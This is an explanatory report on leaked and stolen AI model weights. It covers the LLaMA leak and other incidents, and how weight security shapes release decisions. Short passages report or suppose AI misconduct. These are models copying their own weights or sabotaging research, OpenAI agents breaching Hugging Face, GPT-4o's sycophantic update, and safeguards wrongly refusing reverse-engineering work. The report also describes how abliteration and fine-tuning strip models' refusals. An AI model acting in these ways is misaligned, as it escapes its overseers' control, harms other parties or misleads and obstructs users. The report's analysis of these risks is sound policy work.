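# Leaked and stolen model weights, and how their security affects the release of AI models

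## What are model weights, and why does losing them matter?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. They are stored as ordinary computer files and, together with the code that runs them, make up the working model. Anyone who obtains a copy of the files can run and alter the model without the company that built it, and the company cannot take the copy back. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer. It counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The clear case is Meta's language model LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023.

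Losses of this kind affect every developer's decision about when to let other people use a new model, and in what form. The link is less direct than it looks, because a developer can lose the weights of a model it has never released.

### From training to a file

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units in which each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer. A weight is the strength of one connection between units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the training algorithm adjusts these strengths when the network makes a mistake on an example, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of what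 that money buys is contained in the weights.

The size of the resulting file follows from a simple product:

storage = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model's size in bytes is its number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, which depends on the precision the developer chooses. A parameter takes 4 bytes at 32-bit precision, 2 bytes at 16-bit, 1 byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit, according to *Fine Tuning LLM for Enterprise* (2024). At 2 bytes each, the 65 billion parameters of the largest LLaMA model occupy 130 GB, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Newer models are larger. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) puts GLM-5.1, an open model with 754 billion parameters, at about 1.5 terabytes in 16-bit form.

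RAND counted the large size of weight files as an advantage for the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than one of a few pages of text. Quantisation, or storing each weight with fewer bits, reduces this advantage by shrinking a 16-bit file to a half or a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality.

### Hosted models and models in hand

Most people who use a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) don't have its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API (an interface for programs), and the servers that hold the weights send back answers. The developer or its cloud partner controls those servers. Someone who has the weights can run the model on a computer they supply, without anyone else knowing what they do with it.

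Developers sometimes choose to share their weights. In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", although most of these developers withhold the training data and code. In a *restricted research release*, the developer sends the weights only to approved applicants, which is how Meta first distributed LLaMA.

Weights can also get out without the developer's permission. In a *leak*, someone with legitimate access passes the weights to people the developer did not authorise, or the developer exposes them by accident. In a *theft*, an intruder or a disloyal employee takes them, usually for private use. *Exfiltration* means copying weights out of the developer's systems by any route. Leaks are easier to detect than thefts, because leaked models tend to turn up in public, while a thief who wants a private advantage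 has good reason to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but the public record would look much the same if a competent intelligence service had stolen some.

*Distillation* copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. Someone collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The student has its own weights and usually gains only some of the teacher's skills. Developers routinely distill their own models, but a rival needs only a customer account to attempt it, so distillation may harm a developer even when its weights are secure.

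### What a copy allows, and what it still requires

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on any request, as often as their hardware permits. They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than building a model. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that it serves good and bad purposes equally well, since the same technique can adapt a model to a neglected language or strip out its safeguards.

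Developers build two kinds of safeguards, and both can be removed. Some are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who have the weights can trivially disable these programs. A thief who takes only the weights does not get the programs at all. Other safeguards are in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning can undo that tendency, and so can "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 entries under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

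Users also get forbidden answers from hosted models with carefully worded prompts, and some have weakened the models' safeguards through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. But the host can notice these attempts and respond, while someone with a private copy can keep trying indefinitely.

Running a model without depending on its developer also has legitimate uses, which are why many people want open weights. Hospitals and banks can keep confidential data on their own machines. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation, according to CBS News, because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified reverse engineering as an attack.

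A copy of a model's weights is of little use without the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware cost for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. At 8-bit precision, the model needs at least 405 GB of graphics memory, which takes eight Nvidia H100 chips costing $200,000 or more. At its original 16-bit precision, it needs twice the memory, and the chips cost at least $300,000. Renting chips is often easier than buying them. The memory requirement also tends to fall after a model is released, as people find ways to compress it. *ModuLoRA* (2023) showed that a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, compressed to 2 bits per weight, could be fine-tuned on a single 24 GB graphics card, compared with about 360 GB of memory for a standard method at full precision.

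Whoever holds the weights also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, and needs software that implements it. Free software exists for published models, but someone would have to write it for a stolen model with a secret design. RAND did not think this was much of a barrier, because the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights and a thief might infer it from their structure. It is a real obstacle for an amateur but probably a minor one for a rival company or a state. Running a model also costs far less than training one. RAND cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

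### What the developer loses

A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses each of them "with respect to that copy" once someone has downloaded the weights. After a theft, the developer therefore still has full control over its paying customers' use of the model but cannot control what the thief does with the stolen copy.

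A developer that hosts its own model can ban people who misuse it and withdraw a faulty version. CBS News reports that when Anthropic found in 2026 that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running their own copy, Anthropic could not have seen their requests or cut off their access. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which has since been downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. If someone finds a comparable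 fault in that model, OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch to it.

A copied file of model weights is identical to the original, works without any connection to its source and can be copied again. A hosting site can delete its own version, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can post it elsewhere or share it privately. Mistral AI, a French developer, published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users' computers pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central site to receive a takedown request. NTIA sees some room for legal action against very large or heavily used models, since they are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Researchers have also devised ways to mark a model so that models derived from it can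 be traced. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) judges such marks harder to sustain when the weights are public, and identifying a copy does not recover it.

The remaining loss is commercial. A competitor with the weights gets the product of a training run while paying only for the hardware to use it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, which would help the competitor with its own next model. But Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, which suggests that a stolen model would keep its commercial edge for months rather than years.

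### The stages of release and the reasons for delay

A model passes through several stages, and a developer can pause before any of them. *Training* creates the weights. In *internal deployment*, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, for instance to write code, often while its existence is still secret. A *limited external release* gives selected outside partners hosted access. A *public release* makes the model generally available, either as a hosted service or as downloadable weights. A hosted public release is more like a limited release than a downloadable one, because only the downloadable release gives outsiders the weights themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore draws its critical boundary at the point where weights become public.

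Developers who delay a stage because of danger fear one of three things. The first is *theft of the weights*, which requires hardening, or making the systems that hold the weights more difficult to breach. The second is *misuse by customers*, which requires misuse safeguards: refusals, automatic classifiers that block dangerous requests, and checks on who holds an account. The third is *unauthorised actions by the model*, such as sabotaging research or seizing computing power, which require better training, closer monitoring and tighter limits on what the model can reach.

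The reasons for holding back a model overlap. A thief generally wants to use the weights, perhaps for things the safeguards forbid, and a model acting without authority might copy its own weights to an outside machine. The word "security" adds to the confusion, since a company may hold back a model "for security reasons" because customers could use it to hack others, while having no particular worry about its own servers. The surest way to tell the reasons apart is to look at what the developer does with the extra time.

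These dangers also begin at different times. Customers can misuse a model only once they have access to it, but its weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. Unauthorised actions by the model can also begin before release, in training or internal use, and testers have begun to take this into account. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an "evil Claude" and looking for ways to launch a rogue deployment within the company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports a remark on X by Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

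Delaying a model's public release does little by itself to protect its weights from theft. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own, explains why in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). If a developer takes a model off its public service, outside customers can no longer misuse it, and if it forbids its staff to use the model, the dangers of internal use stop. But once the model is trained, stopping further training does nothing about theft, because the weights are still on the developer's servers. If a company postpones a launch by three months because its defences are too weak, the same weights sit behind the same defences unless it uses the time to strengthen them. Even then, the weights were exposed from the start. On this reasoning, a company that took theft seriously would secure its systems before training, as METR recommends. The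 exposure is apparently current. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5), which grade protection by how capable an attacker it should stop. Reuters could not verify the report.

The argument is strong, but a hosted release still adds to the existing risk of theft, though how much is an open question. A commercial service has to be online and available at nearly all times, which RAND notes restricts how far a developer can isolate the weights. A launch also reveals what the model can do, and METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection. With an open-weight release, RAND says, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies once the weights are public. A developer with doubts about letting strangers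 have the model must therefore settle them before publishing it.

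## Which models have leaked, and how far did the copies spread?

In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of LLaMA only to applicants it had approved, but about a week later the files were on a public file-sharing network. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. An image model from NovelAI, a much smaller company, had leaked five months earlier, and at least three more leaks followed in 2023 and 2024. The cases differ widely in who held the weights beforehand and in how much the leak changed.

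### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it was sharing the models because few researchers could afford to train or run large language models, and so few could study their faults. To prevent misuse, it attached a noncommercial licence and said it would decide case by case whether to give access to applicants from academia, government, civil society and industrial research laboratories. This was a restricted research release, but Meta's announcement said it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, and Guillaume Lample, one of the model's creators, wrote on Twitter that the weights were "open and available" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs*, 2023).

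Applicants filled in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed a signed download link, which the applicant pasted into a script, according to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository. The link worked for anyone who had it.

An anonymous user called "llamanon" then posted a torrent, a small file that lets BitTorrent users find and download a larger one, on the technology board of the web forum 4chan. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, the post appeared on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March, in a thread about role-playing with chatbots. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gives the more usual date of Friday, 3 March.

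The fullest account of how LLaMA leaked comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn and published the transcript of an interview he gave to The Verge on 6 March. Presser had started to download the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found the link that Meta had sent to the leaker. It still worked, and he used it to download LLaMA directly from Meta's servers. He concluded that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records. Because the link worked, there is little doubt that the files leaked through the application process. It is less certain that the approved applicant posted them, since anyone with access to that person's email could have done so.

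### How the copies spread

Someone soon submitted a pull request, or proposed change, to add the torrent to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, the code-hosting site. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and put the torrent link beside Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine took it as a dig at the application process. A second pull request offered a torrent of an alternative set of weights.

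Presser, meanwhile, told his Twitter followers about the working link and put a download script on GitHub. Meta shut the link off within two hours. Presser took 90 minutes to copy everything to a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare, which he chose because it charged nothing for downloads. He said distributing a model this large to a big audience would have cost him thousands of dollars with most providers.

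The complete set was 235 GB, according to shawwn's repository page, *llama-dl*. That is almost exactly the expected size of 118 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. Presser's test download took 98 minutes. RAND's point that large files are easier to guard did not apply here, because Meta was sending the files out itself.

Nobody has a reliable count of the copies. CyberScoop found the model easily available through several torrents within days, and Meta had no log of the BitTorrent downloads. Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of his interview, and he assumed from this that thousands of people had downloaded the model, which is a reasonable guess.

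### What Meta managed to remove

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The company also began asking hosting sites to take down copies. Hugging Face announced in *Legal issue(s)*, a post by staff member osanseviero, that Meta had requested the removal of one user's page as an "unauthorized distribution." Hugging Face invited both sides to discuss the matter in public. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights.

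On 20 March, seventeen days after the torrent, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice through an agent, OpSec Online. The notice covered Presser's repository and most or all of its forks, the copies that other users had made. GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories. Presser's repository held a script that downloaded LLaMA from elsewhere, so the takedown removed several hundred copies of the script but no copies of the model itself.

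Presser filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection, and GitHub restored the material it had removed, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider. Meta apparently took no further legal action. Under US rules, a company that wants to keep disputed material offline after a counter-notice has to go to court, where Meta would have had to argue that a file of learned numbers can be copyrighted. On Hugging Face, a user called Neko-Institute-of-Science offered a converted copy of the smallest model in *LLaMA-7B-HF*, along with a torrent of the whole set labelled 4 April 2023, about a month after the leak.

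Takedowns made the model a little harder to find, and they may have deterred companies and universities, which have to consider legal risk and their reputations. They had much less effect on anonymous individuals. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

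### What people built on LLaMA

Presser recalled that early users on Twitter agreed the leaked model's output was terrible. He traced much of the trouble to Meta's code for generating text, which chose words too randomly and had nothing to stop the model repeating itself. After changing those settings, he judged LLaMA to be close to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

The hardware requirements also fell quickly. The smallest LLaMA needed nearly 30 GB of graphics memory in its original form, Analytics India Magazine reported, but over the first weekend users compressed it enough to run on a single Nvidia RTX 3060, a gaming card. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that runs compressed models on ordinary processors. At 4 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 GB. Willison noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device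 large language model development* that by 11 March someone had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token. Two days later it ran on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day after that on an older phone at one second per token.

The best-known model built on LLaMA in those weeks was Alpaca, which a group at Stanford University announced on 13 March. LLaMA had learned only to continue a text. To make it follow instructions, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (*Alpaca*, 2023) used OpenAI's hosted model text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight rented chips, for less than $100. Alpaca therefore combined Meta's weights with distillation from OpenAI's model. The five student authors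 compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. They acknowledged the limits of this small test of their own model.

Stanford closed the public demonstration of Alpaca on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, as The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported. The training code and data stayed online, so anyone who had the LLaMA weights could reproduce the model for a few hundred dollars.

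The leak probably played no part in Alpaca's development. Meta meant to approve university researchers for access, and Taori and colleagues do not say that they used a leaked copy. They inherited Meta's ban on commercial use and asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. The leak may also have played no part in other academic models from that spring, such as Vicuna, from several universities, and Koala, from Berkeley.

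An anonymous Google employee argued in an internal memo that the leak mattered more for people who would never have passed Meta's screening. The memo also leaked, and the research firm SemiAnalysis authenticated it and published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The employee wrote that much of the new work was happening on top of the leaked weights, and that individuals could ignore licence terms that a corporation had to respect. The employee highlighted a project by Eric Wang, who retrained Alpaca within hours on a single gaming graphics card. He used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional numbers to adjust them. People could share these small files without redistributing Meta's weights, and anyone with a leaked copy could apply them at home. The employee put the cost of training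 at $300 for Vicuna and $100 each for Koala and another model, GPT4All.

The employee was trying to persuade Google to release more of its own work and had reason to make the outsiders' progress sound dramatic. Some of the evidence was weak. Vicuna's makers had used GPT-4 to grade it, a method the employee called "suspect" in the memo. But the dates and low costs do support the narrower claim that within weeks of the leak, a hobbyist could alter a capable language model in an evening.

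### The senators' letter

On 6 June, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), the senior Republican and the Democratic chair of the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks. In their view, Meta had distributed LLaMA with such minimal protections that it should have known the model would spread, and it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk beforehand.

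They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to stop recipients from passing the model on, and how it had tracked the copies since. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers hosted access instead, through an API or in a restricted environment of its own, and whether it had changed its plans for sharing models. Meta had until 15 June to reply.

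The complaint that Meta should have foreseen the leak is hard to rebut. Meta was sending complete copies of the model to people all over the world, and one careless or defiant recipient was enough to cause a leak. Links that identified their recipients could only help Meta trace the source afterwards.

The senators' evidence of harm was thinner. They pointed out that LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. This was accurate, but ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA was a raw model that nobody had yet trained to follow or refuse instructions. As an example of how people had actually used the leaked model, the senators cited automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They attributed the closure of Alpaca's demonstration to incorrect and troubling answers, though Stanford had also cited hosting costs. Three months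 is a short time for serious misuse to come to light, and the senators wrote that the full scope of possible abuse remained to be seen. They also accepted that open models help researchers find faults and keep a few large firms from dominating the field.

### Four other leaks

NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that writes stories and draws pictures, and its customers could use the image model only through the company's servers. In October 2022, days after opening the image generator, NovelAI announced that intruders had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories on the 6th. It said that software and source code had been stolen, but the torrent that the thief, or somebody close to the thief, posted on 4chan also contained the model's weights. NovelAI could secure its accounts afterwards, but this did not remove the torrent. The company had built the model by fine-tuning Stable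 Diffusion, an open-weight image model from the British company Stability AI, so free software that ran Stable Diffusion could run the stolen version with little change. Hobbyists later blended the stolen weights into many of their own models for drawing in the style of Japanese animation.

Stability AI's image model SDXL 0.9 also leaked. The company announced it in June 2023, offering it to the public as a hosted service and sending the weights to researchers who applied for them under a research-only licence. A similar arrangement had failed for Meta in March. By early July, copies were circulating outside the approved group through torrents and re-uploads. The leaker's identity never became clear. Stability AI published the weights of the model's successor, SDXL 1.0, on 26 July, so the leak could matter for only a few weeks.

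At the end of January 2024, an anonymous account on Hugging Face posted a language model called "miqu-1-70b". Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral AI then offered only as a hosted service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon explained on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers, and said the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. Mistral did not try very hard to get it back. Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral. Other users converted the compressed files back into a format suitable for further training and merged the result with other models.

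The last of the four leaks came on 22 July 2024, when a torrent of Llama 3.1 405B appeared on 4chan a day before Meta was due to publish the model for anyone to download. A copy also appeared briefly on Hugging Face under the name "miqu-2". The source of the torrent is not publicly known, but Meta had arranged for several cloud companies to offer the model from the first day, so outsiders may well have had the files already. The weights took up about 810 GB, and few of the people who saw the link could have stored them comfortably, let alone run them. Meta's official release the next day made the unauthorised copy redundant, so it is impossible to say how far that copy would otherwise have spread.

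### Two recalls that failed

Some models have kept circulating against their developer's wishes even though nobody leaked them. Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, in April 2024 and withdrew it within about a day. They said they had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a check for abusive or harmful output that Microsoft required before release. Users had already downloaded the weights, which came with a permissive licence, and reuploaded them elsewhere.

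Much the same happened to VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that turns text into realistic speech with several speakers. Microsoft published it in August 2025 and disabled the code repository in early September, saying that people had used it in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. Other users kept the code and the larger version of the model available. In both cases Microsoft had authorised the original downloads, and the people who re-uploaded the files were mostly doing what the licence allowed.

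### Has anyone stolen a closed frontier model?

No incident so far is a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. LLaMA was among the best models that outsiders could hope to run, but Meta had distributed it. Miqu's developer described it as an old model. NovelAI kept its weights private and suffered a real theft, which is somewhat at odds with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. NovelAI's own notice did not mention weights, which may explain the difference. In any case, the stolen model was a specialised descendant of one that anybody could download.

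The finding by Bengio and colleagues covers only the period up to the end of 2025. The best-known security incidents of 2026 were not weight leaks. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. In the spring, press reports alleged that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation, although Anthropic had opened the model only to selected partners. If those reports are right, the outsiders were sending requests to a copy that Anthropic or its partners still controlled. Such use can do harm while it lasts, and people can save the model's answers and try to distil them. But the host can end the use by closing the account, whereas Meta had no way to cut off people who were using the weights that llamanon leaked.

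Stolen code and trade secrets are also a separate matter from leaked weights. US prosecutors' 2024 case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, concerned files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Such information can help a rival train its own model, but the rival still has to pay for the training. It can also get out without being stolen. The Google employee whose memo SemiAnalysis published thought Google could not keep its knowledge secret because its researchers kept moving to other companies, and assumed that competitors already knew whatever Google knew.

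| Model | Date | Route | Access before the leak or recall | Evidence of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | Intruders broke into company repositories | Hosted service for subscribers | Torrent on 4chan; hobbyists' merged models |
| LLaMA | March 2023 | Torrent made from an approved applicant's download | Restricted research release | Several torrents; 403 GitHub repositories with a download script; converted copy on Hugging Face |
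| SDXL 0.9 | July 2023 | Unidentified leaker | Hosted service; restricted research release of the weights | Torrents and re-uploads |
| miqu-1-70b | January 2024 | Employee of an early-access customer | Selected customers | Public copy on Hugging Face; converted and merged versions |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 July 2024 | Unidentified leaker | Official open-weight release due the next day | Torrent on 4chan; brief copy on Hugging Face |
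| WizardLM-2 (failed recall, not a leak) | April 2024 | Microsoft published and then withdrew it | Open-weight release | Re-uploads by users |
| VibeVoice (failed recall, not a leak) | August–September 2025 | Microsoft published it and then disabled the repository | Open-weight release | Re-uploads of the code and the larger model |

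## Did the leaks make developers release later or less openly?

Meta published LLaMA's successor 137 days after the leak and let almost anyone download it. Stability AI published weights within about three weeks of its leak, Mistral released its next big model as a hosted service, and NovelAI kept selling hosted access. Most of these companies had decided how to release their models before their leaks, so the leaks probably explain little of what they did next.

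### Meta after the LLaMA leak

Meta did not initially change how it released models. Nellis reported in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that on 6 March 2023, three days after the torrent appeared, the company said it would keep sending its AI tools to approved researchers. Meta said it had handled LLaMA like its earlier models and did not plan to change its strategy. In May 2022 it had offered OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, to approved researchers on similar terms. Guzman (2023) wrote in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that most other large developers also carried on as before, which for them meant keeping their weights private.

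The leak cost Meta little money. Meta did not sell access to LLaMA, so it had no LLaMA customers to lose. The model was also not yet in any of Meta's products when the company announced it, according to Fortune (2023).

By June Meta was rethinking how to release the next version. Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman that sharing LLaMA with so many researchers meant "it did leave the building", but that reputable companies had generally respected the ban on commercial use. When Fridman asked what Meta had learned from this about releasing the next model, Zuckerberg talked about the methods outsiders had found for making models safer through fine-tuning, and did not mention controlling access better in his answer. He also said that outsiders' more efficient software had reduced the cost of running Meta's own versions. The Google employee whose memo leaked that spring had noticed the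 same benefit, and called Meta the one clear winner because so many people were improving its model for free.

According to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, Zuckerberg defended openness by arguing that current AI systems were still limited and that Meta's were much smaller than Google's or OpenAI's. But he accepted that Meta would need to reconsider the policy if AI reached superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond that of humans.

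Meta made Llama 2 easier to get than its predecessor, despite political pressure for tighter control. In their letter of 6 June, Hawley and Blumenthal asked whether Meta had rules for withholding models that passed a certain size or became highly capable at particular tasks (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023). Users still had to fill in a form and accept a licence, but they no longer had to be researchers. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission.

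Meta also took less time between releases, with 144 days from LLaMA to Llama 2 compared with 297 from OPT-175B to LLaMA.

The leak may have led Meta to release Llama 2 more openly, but the dates allow other explanations. Meta's documentation says it trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, so work began before the leak. Competitors had meanwhile published models that businesses could use freely, including MPT from the US company MosaicML and Falcon from a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi. A research-only successor to LLaMA would have lost users to these models even without the leak. After the success of ChatGPT, most large technology companies were also in a hurry to release AI models.

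Meta did hold back two models that summer. In June it announced Voicebox, a model that generates speech, but kept the model and code private because of the risk of misuse. It also postponed the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, saying it had not had enough time to red-team it (attack it in search of harmful behaviour). Both decisions came within months of the leak, but Meta's stated concern was what people would do with the models, not whether the files were secure.

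### From Llama to Muse

Meta kept publishing its main language models for almost two more years. On 23 July 2024, the day after Llama 3.1 405B leaked, it released that model on schedule, and Zuckerberg published an open letter defending the policy. In response to calls for American companies to close their models to keep them from China, he wrote that adversaries were good at espionage, that a model small enough to fit on a thumb drive was fairly easy to steal, and that most technology companies were far from being able to prevent such theft. He did not present this as a lesson from the LLaMA leak, but none of the other developers argued as directly that withholding weights may not protect them.

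The letter also said that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to them was not its business. This reason depended on circumstances at Meta that later changed.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). He was referring to the risks of superintelligence, the condition he had set two years earlier. By then Llama 4 had disappointed users, and Meta was spending heavily on a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change to the poor reception of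 Llama 4.

That account makes commercial sense, but it is incomplete, because a weak model alone doesn't give a company a reason to keep the next one closed. Perhaps Meta had spent so much to catch up that it no longer wanted to give the results to its competitors. No leak of Meta's weights is publicly known from the 21 months between the Llama 3.1 torrent and Muse Spark, so if leaks made Meta close its models, it reacted very late.

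The short closed period ended on 10 August 2026, when Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that can run on a computer with a single graphics card. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which suggests that the reorganisation contributed to the pause. He argued that spreading AI widely prevents any company, government or machine from gaining too much power, and that the United States needs to lead in open models. He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. The essay deals at length with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but not with leaked or stolen weights.

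Meta released both a closed model and an open one in the same week. On Monday 12 October it released Muse Wonder, its most advanced model, without publishing the weights. Prices run up to $200 a month, and Meta offers the most advanced versions directly to businesses, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*. On Thursday it published Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, for anyone to download. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public, and that its licence has limited commercial terms.

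Meta thus sold its best model and gave away a lesser one three days later, with the same history of leaks behind both decisions. The obvious difference between the two models is how much Meta could earn from each. Meta now had a model to sell, so Zuckerberg's 2024 commercial argument no longer applied to it.

### Stability AI, Mistral and NovelAI

Stability AI released SDXL 1.0 on 26 July 2023, about three weeks after leaked copies of version 0.9 began to circulate. It was more open than its predecessor, since anyone could download the weights and use them commercially. But Stability had announced before the leak that it planned a full open release in mid-July, so the release came slightly late, if anything.

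Stability did become more restrictive later. In December 2023 it introduced paid memberships for commercial use of its newer models, and in June 2024 it published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a licence that also required many businesses to pay. The company was short of money at the time. Licence fees don't prevent leaks, but they bring in revenue from customers who want to stay within the law.

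The miqu leak does not seem to have made Mistral less open, since the company was giving some models away and selling others both before and after it. Its next major model, Mistral Large, came out about four weeks after the leak, on 26 February 2024. Mistral kept the weights private and sold hosted access through its own service and through Microsoft, but Mistral Medium had been hosted-only too. In April the company published the weights of a large new model, Mixtral 8x22B, and in July it released those of Mistral Large 2 for research use, with a paid licence for businesses. Mensch's good-humoured reaction to the leak also suggests that he was not about to change the company's release policy.

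NovelAI had the most reason of the four developers to slow down, because it was the only one that suffered an intrusion and the only one that was selling the leaked model as a product. Its next major image model came out in October 2023, about a year after the theft. Its small team also built and released two text models, Clio and Kayra, in between, so the gap may only reflect where the company put its effort. NovelAI kept its image service running after the breach and sold the new model as a hosted service too.

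| Leaked model | Next major release | Interval after the leak | Change in access | Developer's stated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | NovelAI's second anime image model, October 2023 | About a year | None: hosted for subscribers | Announced the breach and kept the service running |
| LLaMA, 3 March 2023 | Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | 137 days | More open: weights for almost anyone, with commercial use | At first, no change of strategy; later, outsiders' work had been useful |
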